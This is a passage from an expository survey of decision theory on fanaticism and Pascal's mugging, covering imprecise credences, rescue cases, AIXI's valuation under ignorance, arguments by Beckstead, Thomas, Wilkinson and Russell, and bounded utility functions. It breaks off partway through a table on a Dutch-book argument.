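Unanimity requires paying the mugger to have positive expected value on every probability function in the agent's set, so a positive lower probability for his promise is not always enough. Suppose one function assigns a probability of 10^-20 to the promise but 10^-15 to the hypothesis that paying him will cause an equally large harm. On that function, paying has negative expected value however large the payoff is, provided the possible harm grows with it.

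### Rescue cases

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism that he says is compatible with imprecise credences. It covers only rescues in which every affected person either lives or dies, all the lives are equally good, and all the deaths are equally bad. On this view, for any number of people an agent can save for sure, and any positive probability, saving some larger number with that probability would be better.

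In his example, a volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one of them. The small island has one person on it, and the boat is certain to reach it. The large island has four people on it, but the boat has only a one-in-three chance of getting there. The argument that the captain should head for the large island goes as follows:

1. Suppose first that the captain does not know which of the five people is on which island, and that every arrangement is equally likely. Each person has a 1/5 chance of being on the small island and a 4/5 chance of being on the large one. Heading for the small island gives each of them a 3/15 chance of survival, and heading for the large island gives each of them 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15.
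2. In a rescue, it is better if every affected person has a greater chance of survival. Heading for the large island is therefore better in this version.
3. In the original case, the captain knows who is where. But each choice saves the same number of people in each state of the ocean as it does in the first version, and it does not matter which people they are. Each choice is therefore exactly as good in one version as in the other.
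4. So heading for the large island is better in the original case too.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the small island has n people, the large island has m, and the boat has a probability p of reaching the large island, then heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance of survival when p × m is greater than n. With n = 1, m = 10^18 and p = 10^-16, each person's chance of survival is 100 times as high if the boat heads for the large island.

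Each person in this argument only compares a smaller chance of survival with a greater one, so no one has to trade a good for a small chance of a larger good. Even someone who rounds down tiny probabilities in their own life can prefer the greater chance. The argument also doesn't require the value of a rescue to be proportional to the number of lives it saves. But an agent that rounds down when judging what is best overall has to reject one of the argument's steps.

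For imprecise credences, Kowalczyk assumes that one option is better than another if and only if it is better on every admissible probability. The argument then works if every admissible probability of reaching the large island is at least some fixed positive number. For example, if the probabilities range from 10^-20 to 10^-12, heading for the large island is better than saving one person for certain if the large island has more than 10^20 people. Kowalczyk acknowledges that the argument fails if the probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero. For any population m, some admissible probability is then below 1/m, and on that probability everyone has a better chance of being saved if the boat heads for the small island. Heading for the large island is therefore at best not worse than heading for the small one.

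The argument therefore shows what follows if an agent's probabilities stay above some positive number, but not that they must. It still poses a difficulty for anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism by making a lower probability very small but positive.

Kowalczyk also discusses a harder problem, in which infinitely many people stand in a row. The first rescue plan has a 1/3 chance of saving only the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. The second plan has the same chances of saving the same numbers of people, but it saves only the second person in the first case, the next two in the second, and the next four in the third. If it does not matter who survives, the plans are equally good. But everyone has a better chance of survival under the first plan. The first person's chance is 1 instead of 0, the second person's is 2/3 instead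 of 1/3, and the next two people's are 4/9 instead of 2/9. The principles behind the argument therefore conflict when there is no limit to how many people a plan might save.

Kowalczyk also proposes an explanation of why people hesitate over fanatical choices even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. With a margin of error of 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 to 9 in 400 quadrillion, so the expected number of lives saved would be between 0.25 and 2.25. A donor who could instead save one life for certain should then be unsure which choice is better. Kowalczyk distinguishes this uncertainty about the right probability from an imprecise credence, but in both cases a large enough payoff makes the gamble better across the whole range. If the donation might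 save 500 quadrillion lives, for example, the expected number saved is between 1.25 and 11.25, which is more than one even at the low end.

### Universal agents with imprecise beliefs

Imprecise probabilities also arise in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Its hypotheses are programs that predict what it will perceive, some of which eventually stop making predictions. No procedure can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for what happens next may add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it could represent ignorance instead.

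Suppose the programs give a probability of 0.5 to the next observation being A and 0.4 to its being B, and the other 0.1 is missing. On the second interpretation, the agent's credal set contains every way of dividing the missing 0.1 between A and B. The probability of A then ranges from 0.5 to 0.6. If A is worth 10 units and B is worth 2, the expected utility ranges from 6 to 6.8.

Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, a method of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1. It assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation, so the answer here is 6. Gilboa and Schmeidler had shown that, for bounded utilities, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, so an agent that maximises the integral is using gamma-maximin.

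They prove that AIXI's standard way of valuing policies is a special case of this method if its rewards are never negative, can be zero, and are discounted over time so that their total stays finite. Then treating the missing probability as death gives the same value as treating it pessimistically as ignorance, because the worst continuation brings no further reward. They also prove that an optimal policy exists for a much wider class of utility functions. If a program can approximate the agent's utilities and probabilities from below, another program can do the same for the value of the best policy. This is not always possible with the standard method when rewards can be negative.

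The proof that an optimal policy exists requires utility to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to total utility. Without this condition, the agent may have no best policy. For example, an agent that can claim a reward of 1 − 1/t once, at any time t, always does better by waiting one more step, but gets nothing if it waits forever.

Continuity also excludes unbounded utilities. AIXI has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so any continuous utility function over the resulting histories has a finite maximum and minimum. The theorem about optimal policies therefore does not apply to an agent whose utility grows without limit with the number of happy days.

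The Choquet integral can still give a value to unbounded nonnegative utilities, but under the conditions of de Blanc's second theorem this value is infinite for every policy. His proof uses environments that never stop producing perceptions, so their programs have no missing probability for the agent to treat pessimistically. Every member of the credal set must give each of these environments at least its fixed positive weight in AIXI's prior. Their lower probabilities are therefore above zero, and their payoffs still grow faster than those probabilities shrink.

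Wyeth and Hutter say that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They suggest someone might instead find a principled way to redistribute it so the probabilities add up to 1. The agent would then have precise credences again, and de Blanc's theorem would still apply if its utilities were unbounded.

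## Arguments for fanaticism when the chances are known

Refusing the bank's offer of 10^18 units on fifty-three heads in a row is harder to justify than refusing the mugger's, because the agent's credence needs no correction. An agent that is sure the coin is fair should have a credence equal to the known chance, about 10^-16. An infinitesimal credence would be too low, and a range would represent doubt that the agent doesn't have. To refuse, the agent has to hold that a 10^-16 chance of the prize is no better than keeping 1 unit. There are several arguments that this view is untenable once the prize is large enough, and none of them relies on the premise that agents should maximise expected value.

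### One per cent at a time

Suppose an urn holds 99 white balls and one black ball. A player draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and wins only if every ball drawn is white. With no draws, the player gets one year of happy life for certain. Each extra draw cuts the chance of winning by 1% and multiplies the prize by ten.

| Draws | Chance of winning | Years of happy life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
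| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10^100 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^-5 | 10^1,000 |
| 3,666 | 10^-16 | 10^3,666 |

The first draw offers ten years instead of one, with a 1% risk of getting nothing, which looks like a good trade. Every later draw offers the same terms. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, the devil offers a dying person 50,000 such trades, each of which cuts the probability of a payoff by 0.1%. The person accepts them all and almost certainly dies that night.

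The general argument is as follows:

1. For any prize and any chance of getting it, a large enough increase in the prize makes up for cutting the chance by 1%.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. By the first premise, we can start from any sure good and make a series of improvements, each of which cuts the chance by 1%. About 3,700 cuts take certainty to 10^-16, and about 23,000 take it to 10^-100.
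4. By the second premise, the last gamble in the series is better than the sure good.

The conclusion is fanaticism. Wilkinson calls a version of the first premise Minimal Trade-Offs. The cut can be any fixed percentage, not just 1%, if the series is long enough.

When the chances are known, an agent with imprecise or infinitesimal credences has to deny one of the two premises, like any other agent. An agent that accepts a known chance of 10^-100 should also accept the mugger's promise if its credence in that promise is at least 10^-100. But if its credence is infinitesimal, the argument doesn't apply, because no finite number of 1% cuts turns a positive real probability into an infinitesimal one. Nor does it apply if the agent's lower probability for the promise is zero, because every positive chance is then higher than some probability in its range. The argument therefore gives neither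 agent a reason to pay the mugger.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of the value of gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness, their name for fanaticism.
- Timidity. However strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there is some payoff and some slight decrease in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for.
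- Intransitivity. For some A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

They do not defend intransitivity, but they think the problems with the other two options could reasonably make someone more confident in it.

Bounded utility functions are timid because a payoff near the upper bound can hardly be improved. Rounding down is timid near its threshold. An agent with a threshold of one in a trillion would accept the first 2,749 draws from the urn and refuse the next, although every draw is offered on the same terms.

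Suppose a timid agent would not exchange a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives for one with a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Beckstead and Thomas get from the first gamble to the second in small steps. In the first step, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of winning cases the machinery malfunctions and saves 999. In the second, a winning ticket saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machinery malfunctions. Compared with the step before, each step saves ten times as many lives in 99% of winning cases and one fewer in the rest. After 1,000 steps, a malfunction saves nobody, and the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. The timid agent therefore has to reject at least one of these steps.

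The agent might reply that it is more confident that fanaticism is wrong than that every step is an improvement. Wilkinson doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve this much trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they also weaken the intuitions that support the later steps of the argument, which compare one tiny chance with another.

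### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson's second argument relies on a principle he calls Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should still be at least as good when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number.

Suppose an agent prefers a 10^-16 chance of saving a vast number of lives to saving one life for certain, but thinks no prize at those odds is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If we multiply every payoff in the first comparison by 1,000, the agent no longer prefers the gamble, which violates Scale Independence.

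To avoid this, the agent could hold that no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest sure good. But then, somewhere between certainty and 10^-16, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial gain at the higher one. Wilkinson finds such sensitivity to probability absurd, and points out that people could seldom measure probabilities precisely enough to act on it.

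Bounded utility functions violate Scale Independence, while rounding down typically produces the sharp break. Violating Scale Independence seems easier to defend than accepting the sharp break. Wilkinson argues that value has no natural unit, so an agent's choices should not depend on the scale. But someone could think that every life matters equally and still be more cautious when more lives are at stake.

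Imprecise credences can make the break less sharp when the evidence doesn't determine which side of it a probability is on. Wilkinson replies that the agent will then often be indifferent or have no determinate ranking. Imprecision can't produce either result for the bank's offer, because every member of the credal set assigns the same chance.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Wilkinson's third argument adapts an objection to averageism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. If averageism is true, whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since this affects whether the child would raise or lower the average. Jeff McMahan made this objection in 1981, though people often credit it to Derek Parfit. The new version is about risk:

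1. The value of an outcome is the total value of everything that ever happens, including what happened in ancient Egypt.
2. Nothing we do now can change ancient Egypt, and events we can't change should not affect which of our options is better.
3. So if we add the same amount of value to every outcome of two gambles, their ranking should not change.

Wilkinson calls the third claim Background Independence. An agent with a bounded utility function will often violate it, because saving lives today adds less utility if the past was so good that total utility is already near its upper bound.

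Background Independence alone does not imply fanaticism. An agent that uses tail discounting, for example, satisfies it, because adding 1,000 units to every outcome raises the value of each gamble by exactly 1,000. An argument for fanaticism must also cover cases in which the background is uncertain. Beckstead and Thomas do this by considering lives in a distant galaxy, as the table illustrates with simple numbers.

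| | 99% | 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Option X creates | 1,000,000 lives | 0 |
| Option Y creates | 0 | 1,000 lives |
| The distant galaxy contains | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| Total with X | 1,001,000 lives | 0 |
| Total with Y | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives |

X is clearly better than Y if we ignore the galaxy, since it has a much higher chance of creating far more lives. If the galaxy makes no difference, X is still better when we include it. In the bottom two rows, the choice is then between a 99% chance of about a million lives and 1,000 lives for certain, which is the first of the 1% steps. The same method supports every later step, so anyone who rejects a step has to let the distant galaxy affect the choice.

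Separability is the principle that unaffected lives make no difference, even when their number is uncertain. It may be less obvious than it looks. Suppose a distant civilisation will survive if a coin lands heads, and we can choose a plan that saves our own civilisation on heads or one that saves it on tails. Someone might reasonably prefer the tails plan, because it guarantees that at least one civilisation survives. This preference violates Separability, because the two plans are equally good if we ignore the distant civilisation.

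### Russell's objection

Russell argues that Separability cannot be true in general if the number of happy lives is all that matters. His proof adapts one by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), which Goodsell had applied to population ethics. It relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

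Lottery W is the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes, so it creates 2^n lives if the first head comes on toss n. Lotteries X and Y also depend on a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

| First head on toss | W | X and Y, bonus heads | X and Y, bonus tails | X + Y | W + W |
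|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 and 7 | 7 and 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 and 15 | 15 and 1 | 16 | 16 |

X creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each number is one less than W creates with the same probability, so W stochastically dominates X. W also dominates Y for the same reason. Suppose one lottery is held here and another in a distant galaxy. By Separability, W in both places is better than X here and W there, which is better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so W in both places would have to be better than itself.

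A defender of the galaxy argument can restrict Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is all the 1% steps need. Russell agrees that restricted principles, together with stronger assumptions elsewhere, can still support fanaticism. But the original reason for accepting Separability was that lives we can't affect are irrelevant, and this reason applies equally to finite and infinite gambles. Russell concludes only that neither argument he examines is persuasive as it stands, and he does not decide whether fanaticism is true.

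### The St. Petersburg argument against fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas also use a gamble of this kind to argue against fanaticism directly:

1. Take any payoff x₀. If fanaticism is true, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on.
2. Let G be a gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.
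3. G is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ and otherwise nothing, because it gives the same chance of x₂ and its other prizes are better than nothing. So G is better than x₁ for certain. By the same reasoning, it is better than every other prize it could pay.

Suppose an agent has a ticket for one play of G and can swap it for a ticket for another, independent play. The agent would prefer the second ticket to any possible outcome of the first, but before either is played, the tickets are equally good. A fanatic therefore has to give up the principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. Ord is willing to give this up for infinite gambles, but agents with such preferences are vulnerable to the money pump that Kosonen describes.

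Fanatics also have trouble with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than any given sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and can spend their resources on either a finite utopia or research into infinite payoffs. If they were fanatics, they would probably keep funding the research even as they became more and more certain that it would fail.

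The problem with G depends on its endless list of prizes. If G stopped after 1,000 tosses, getting its largest prize for certain would be better than playing it, and there would be no conflict. A finite agent could never receive a prize whose description was too long to store. But it could have some credence that someone will offer G, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics are likely to prefer any positive real probability of playing such a game to any finite good. A defender of infinitesimal credences can reply that, although the chances within G are known, the agent may have only an infinitesimal credence that anyone could run the game or deliver an infinite payoff. The agent would still need a reason for that credence, and the credence would have to be small enough to offset the infinite value.

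### A permissive middle position

These arguments suggest that rationality might require neither fanaticism nor its opposite. Russell mentions Christian Tarsney's permissive theory of risk, in which no particular utility function is mandatory. On such a view, one agent can rationally stake a unit on fifty-three heads and another can rationally refuse.

It would still be irrational for an agent to plan to exchange every possible result of a St. Petersburg game for a ticket to another one, since that plan is sure to give up a better option. The agent must be willing to keep at least some of the prizes, but it may choose which. Until it faces such a game, it can maximise expected value as consistently as it likes.

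At the other extreme, an agent might always prefer a certain gain of 1 unit to an extra 1% chance of a larger gain, however large. This leads to a cycle. Suppose 100 equally likely tickets pay 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units. The agent is offered a trade that lowers the ticket paying 100 to 1 and adds 1 unit to every other ticket. If the top ticket had started at 0, accepting would amount to adding 1 unit to every ticket, and refusing would amount to adding 100 units to that one ticket, so the agent accepts under its rule. The tickets then pay 1 to 100 units again, in a different order, and the trade can be repeated. After 100 such trades, each of which the agent considers an improvement, every ticket pays what it did at the start. With a cutoff of 10^-16 instead of 1%, the cycle would take 10^16 trades, so nobody could exploit it in practice, but the preferences would still be inconsistent.

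A permissive view can also allow an agent to have no preference between the bank's bet and keeping its 1 unit. Applying maximality to an imprecise credence has a similar result, but here the agent's credence is precise and its preferences are incomplete. To show that the agent may refuse the bank, one therefore has to argue that preferences can be incomplete, since an argument for imprecise credences is not enough. The agent also has to keep track of its earlier choices. Otherwise, like an agent using maximality, it might buy the bet for 1 unit and then sell it for half a unit.

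The permissive view answers the step argument by denying that an agent has to accept every 1% cut in probability in exchange for a larger prize. Critics may object that this view permits too much, because an agent could rationally give up a guaranteed utopia for a 10^-100 chance of a better one.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney also argues that background uncertainty limits which choices are permissible in practice. An agent that cares about the total value of the world is uncertain about most of that total, because it depends on things the agent can't affect. This uncertainty can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe option. Any agent that accepts stochastic dominance must then choose the long shot, whether or not its utility function is bounded.

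Suppose we can either add 1 unit of value to the world for certain or take a 10^-16 chance of adding 10^18 units. For any total value we might hope the world reaches, the safe option makes the difference only if the background value falls short of that total by 1 unit or less. The gamble makes the difference if it succeeds and the background value falls short by up to 10^18 units. In the table, background values are most likely near some middle value and become half as likely with every 10^17 units away from it in either direction.

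| Target for the world's total value | Extra chance of reaching it with the safe option | Extra chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 below the middle | 3 × 10^-21 | 5 × 10^-20 |
| The middle | 3 × 10^-18 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| 10^18 above the middle | 3 × 10^-21 | 5 × 10^-17 |

The gamble gives a better chance of reaching every possible target, including those not in the table, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. An agent cannot justify refusing the gamble as caution, because the safe option is less likely to reach even a very low target.

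The result depends on how uncertain the background is. If background values became half as likely with every 10^10 units instead, the safe option would be better at reaching low targets, and a larger prize would not change this. For the gamble to dominate, the background uncertainty has to be roughly at least as wide as 1 divided by the probability of success, so a gamble with a 10^-100 chance would need a background uncertain by about 10^100 units. The shape of the distribution also matters, because with a normal distribution, very low values become unlikely too quickly for the gamble to dominate.

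Stochastic dominance therefore agrees with expected value on many long shots but not on the most extreme ones. It also gives little guidance on Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal extra happy days of life. If Pascal cares only about his own life, his uncertainty about how many happy days he will have anyway spans far fewer than 10^16 days.

A defender of imprecise credences can deny that a single distribution describes our uncertainty about distant galaxies. If some distributions in the agent's credal set give the background a narrow spread, the gamble doesn't dominate under those distributions, and the agent may be permitted to refuse it. This reply is reasonable because the agent might know the gamble's chances exactly but almost nothing about the galaxies.

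For agents that round down, background uncertainty leads to what Wilkinson calls the Indology Objection. Such an agent would take the safe option if it knew the background value, whatever that value was. If it also accepts stochastic dominance, it must choose the gamble while the value is unknown, against the preference it knows it would have if it learned more. Russell replies that the general principle behind this objection, that agents should defer to preferences they know they would have with more information, is itself inconsistent with fanaticism. In the case of the two tickets for G, the fanatic knows that it would prefer the second ticket after learning what the first pays, whatever that is, but it has no reason to prefer the second now.

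### Doubting the coin

One might reply that nobody ever knows a chance of 10^-16 exactly, because the coin might be biased or whoever reported that it is fair might be lying. These arguments would then be about a situation that no real agent faces.

But doubt about a tiny chance usually makes the chance larger, as with the coin that might have two heads. If the player has a credence of one in a billion that the urn contains no black ball, the steps never reach a chance as small as 10^-16. An agent that accepts every step still gives up a sure good for a one-in-a-billion chance.

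Doubt could also justify an imprecise credence. Suppose every member of the agent's credal set gives a probability of at least 1/2 to the coin being fair and the bank being honest. The lower probability of winning is then at least 5.5 × 10^-17. At that probability, a prize of 10^18 is worth about 55 units, so maximality and gamma-maximin both require the agent to stake its 1 unit. The agent would be permitted to refuse however large the prize only if the lower probability of winning were zero. If it were zero because the agent's lower probability for the bank being honest was zero, gamma-maximin would also require the agent to refuse to stake 1 unit on a single toss for a prize of 100.

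The agent could instead doubt only the prize, since a bank that has always paid 100 units may be unable to pay 10^18. This doubt is a good reason to refuse most real offers, but it means the agent no longer knows the chance of getting the prize, as with the mugger's offer. It also doesn't settle which option would be better if the bank could pay. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that fanatical choices may seem wrong partly because of worries about trickery and unreliable evidence, and that such a choice might be reasonable in an unusually simple and clearly specified case.

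## Bounded utility functions

An agent can also refuse both the bank and the mugger by limiting the utility of the prize, without changing the probabilities. A utility function is bounded above if there is a finite number it never exceeds, bounded below if there is a finite number it never falls below, and bounded if both are true.

### One sure day against any prize

Suppose an agent cares only about how many happy days it has. Let v be that number, and let the utility of v days be:

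u(v) = 1 − e^(−v/k), where k is 1 million days

Every extra day adds some utility, but the total never reaches 1. One day is worth about 0.000001, a thousand days about 0.001, a million days 0.63 and ten million days 0.99995.

In the standard mugging, with a happy day as the unit, the agent would lose about 10^-6 of utility by paying. Every prize is worth less than 1, so a 10^-16 chance of any prize is worth less than 10^-16. The sure day is worth at least ten billion times as much, so the agent refuses 10^18 days and would refuse 3↑↑↑↑3 too. It also refuses the bank, because the calculation is the same when the chance is known.

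More generally, suppose that getting nothing has a utility of 0 and the ceiling is B. A chance p of winning a prize is then worth at most p × B. No prize can make the gamble better than a sure v if:

p ≤ u(v) / B

If p is above this critical probability and utility can get arbitrarily close to B, the agent will accept if the prize is large enough. The critical probability for giving up one day is about 10^-6. An agent with a credence of 2 × 10^-6 in the promise would give up a day if the mugger promised more than about 693,000 days.

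The critical probability for one day is about 1/k, so the agent will refuse a 10^-16 chance of any prize only if k is no more than about 10^16.

### Close to the ceiling

An agent that is assured of ten million happy days, or about 27,000 years, has a utility of 1 − e^(−10) out of a maximum of 1, so it can gain at most about 4.5 × 10^-5 more. Suppose someone offers to replace those days with 10^1,000 days, but with a risk r of losing everything. The gamble is worth less than 1 − r, so the agent refuses if r is about 4.5 × 10^-5 (1 in 22,000) or more, however large the prize.

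How cautious the agent is depends on how quickly its utility approaches the ceiling. The function v/(v + k) has the same ceiling and gives almost the same utility to one day, but it levels off much more slowly. The table shows the level of risk at which each agent refuses every prize.

| Days already assured | 1 − e^(−v/k) | v/(v + k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 50% |
| 10 million | 0.0045% | 9% |
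| 100 million | 4 × 10^-44 | 1% |

The slower function is much more reasonable, but its headroom also shrinks towards zero, so the problem returns at larger numbers of days.

Near-indifference to large gains also affects choices with ordinary probabilities. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, an agent chooses between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is already extremely close to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, so the agent chooses the first bet.

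An agent with a bounded utility function can still make sacrifices for tiny probabilities. Suppose an agent with the exponential function will have 100 million happy days unless an accident, with a probability of 10^-11, leaves it with none. It can either add a day to both outcomes or reduce the probability of the accident by 10^-16. The extra day adds almost no utility unless the accident happens, so it adds only about 10^-11 × 10^-6 = 10^-17 to expected utility. Reducing the risk adds about 10^-16, so the agent gives up the sure day.

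Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case in which the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but cannot quite rule out that someone forged them. As an illustration, suppose the past was worth 20 million units if the records are true and nothing if they are forged, the chance of forgery is one in a million, and k is 1 million units. A benefit of 1,000 units that arrives only if the records are true has an expected utility of about 2 × 10^-12. A benefit of 10 units that arrives only if they are forged has an expected utility of about 10^-11. A bounded agent therefore prefers helping a few people in the one-in-a-million case to helping many more in the almost certain case.

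### Is the ceiling arbitrary?

Nothing about happy days seems to favor a k of 1 million over a k of 1 billion. A defender can reply that k describes the agent's attitude to risk, and that choices between ordinary gambles can reveal it. An agent with k = 1 million would refuse to stake 693,000 sure days on a fair coin, whatever the prize for heads. Someone with firm views about coin tosses for very long lives can work out k from those views and apply it to a chance of 10^-16 without any intuition about numbers that small. Ordinary choices don't reveal a rounding threshold in this way.

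This reply depends on treating risk aversion as part of the utility function. Beckstead and Thomas compare this approach with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which represents attitudes to risk with a separate function r that transforms the probabilities. A chance p of a prize y is worth r(p) × u(y). As long as r(p) is above zero, this value grows without limit if u does, so even extreme risk aversion does not prevent fanaticism. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory and wants a bounded utility function has to defend the bound as a claim about how good outcomes are.

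### What already exists, and what could be worse

If a bounded agent's utility function covers the whole world, a good enough past can bring its utility close to its upper bound, as in the argument about ancient Egypt. The exponential function avoids part of this problem, because adding the same known background w to every outcome multiplies every difference in utility by e^(−w/k) and so leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. With v/(v + k), the ranking can change. An agent that uses this function and already has 10^17 days would give up one of them for a 10^-16 chance of a large enough prize, but it would refuse if it had only that one day.

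But the exponential utility function has no lower bound. If v can be negative, with −1 standing for a day of misery, utility falls faster and faster as the misery increases. An agent with k = 1 million would give up a happy day to remove a 10^-16 risk of 23 million days of misery. An agent that valued every day equally would do so only if the risk were of more than 10^16 days of misery. Bounding utility from above in this way makes the agent much easier to threaten.

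No choice of k can solve this. If adding the same fixed amount to every outcome never changes how an increasing utility function ranks gambles, the function must be linear or exponential, and neither kind is bounded both above and below. An agent whose utility function is bounded in both directions therefore has to let the background affect its choices.

A lower bound on utility is also harder to defend than an upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound, because further years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. Suppose the utility of v days of misery is −v/(v + k), where k is one million. An agent certain to face ten million days of misery has a utility of about −0.909. It would accept a 90% risk of any greater amount of misery in return for a 10% chance of none, since the expected utility of that gamble is always above −0.9.

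### Do finite agents have bounded utilities anyway?

An agent with m bits of memory can distinguish at most 2^m outcomes. It can therefore assign only finitely many utilities, one of which is the highest, so its utility function is bounded.

However, the upper bound on an agent's utilities can be very high. An agent that distinguishes only two outcomes can give them utilities of 0 and 10^100. If it stores utilities in the 64-bit format, a large enough prize can outweigh 1 unit of utility at any probability above about 5.6 × 10^-309, including 10^-16.

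It also matters whether the limit is on the values the agent can represent, the values it cares about, or the values that exist.

If an agent's utilities are bounded only because it cannot represent larger values, more memory would raise the bound. An agent that knows this should take its highest number to mean "at least this much", since the limit on its memory gives it no reason to think that the prize is worth no more than that.

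The agent with the exponential utility function can easily write down both 10^100 days and 10^200 days. It prefers the second, but by less than e^(−10^94). It refuses the mugger because it values the extra days so little, and more memory wouldn't change that.

The claim that larger values do not exist could be about physics or about value. If the universe can hold only so many happy days, the mugger's promise is false, but the agent is not certain of this limit, and any credence in a larger universe still multiplies the promised payoff. If value itself levels off, the promise might be true and still not matter. Beckstead and Thomas allow that value might level off for extra years in one person's life, though they doubt it, and they find this less plausible for other goods. On the most natural understanding of utilitarianism, for instance, improving n lives by a given amount is n times as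 good as improving one.

### The axiomatic case

The formal case for bounded utility began with the St. Petersburg game. Karl Menger observed in 1934 that only a bounded utility function avoids every version of the paradox. As *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) states the result, the game has a finite price for every possible sequence of prizes if and only if utility is bounded.

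Whether rationality requires a bound depends on which gambles an agent must be able to rank. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms usually cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and an agent with unbounded utilities can satisfy all the axioms. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not prove that such an agent will maximise expected utility in gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

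Leonard Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces this to two features of his theory. The possible states of the world can be divided into an infinite sequence of events, each with positive probability, and every way of assigning outcomes to states is an act that the agent can rank. If utility were unbounded above, we could assign each event of probability p an outcome with utility of at least 1/p. The resulting act would have infinite expected utility. Improving one of its outcomes would make the act better but leave its expected utility infinite, so expected utility could not represent the agent's ranking.

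The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* objects that this argument is circular if people prefer Savage's axioms because they imply a bound. A defender therefore needs some other reason to apply the axioms to infinite gambles.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) offers such grounds by extending two familiar principles. The sure-thing principle says that if A is at least as good as B whether or not some event happens, then A is at least as good as B overall. The Countable Sure Thing Principle extends this to an infinite list of possible cases. Countable Independence similarly extends a principle about lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries. It says that replacing each prize with one at least as good yields a lottery at least as good as the original, even if there are infinitely many prizes.

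Agents with unbounded utilities violate both principles. Like the fanatic with two tickets for G, such an agent would swap any winnings from a St. Petersburg game for a new ticket, even if every prize on the new ticket were 1 unit smaller. The countable principle would then imply that the new ticket is better than the original, although it is clearly worse before anyone tosses a coin. According to Russell and Isaacs, people with such preferences choose dominated strategies, pay to avoid information and reject expert advice.

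A bounded agent satisfies both principles because its expected utilities always converge. If k is 1 million days, a St. Petersburg ticket that gives 2, 4, 8 and so on happy days is worth about 20 happy days for certain. The agent would exchange winnings of 16 days or less for a new ticket and keep winnings of 32 or more.

Vann McGee made a related argument using a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Trust in Bayes* reports his claim that any agent with unbounded utility is vulnerable to one. A simple version uses a fair coin tossed until it lands heads.

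| | Lose if the first head is on | Win if the first head is on |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | toss 1: 1 unit | toss 2: 3 units |
| Bet 2 | toss 2: 4 units | toss 3: 9 units |
| Bet 3 | toss 3: 10 units | toss 4: 21 units |
| Bet 4 | toss 4: 22 units | toss 5: 45 units |

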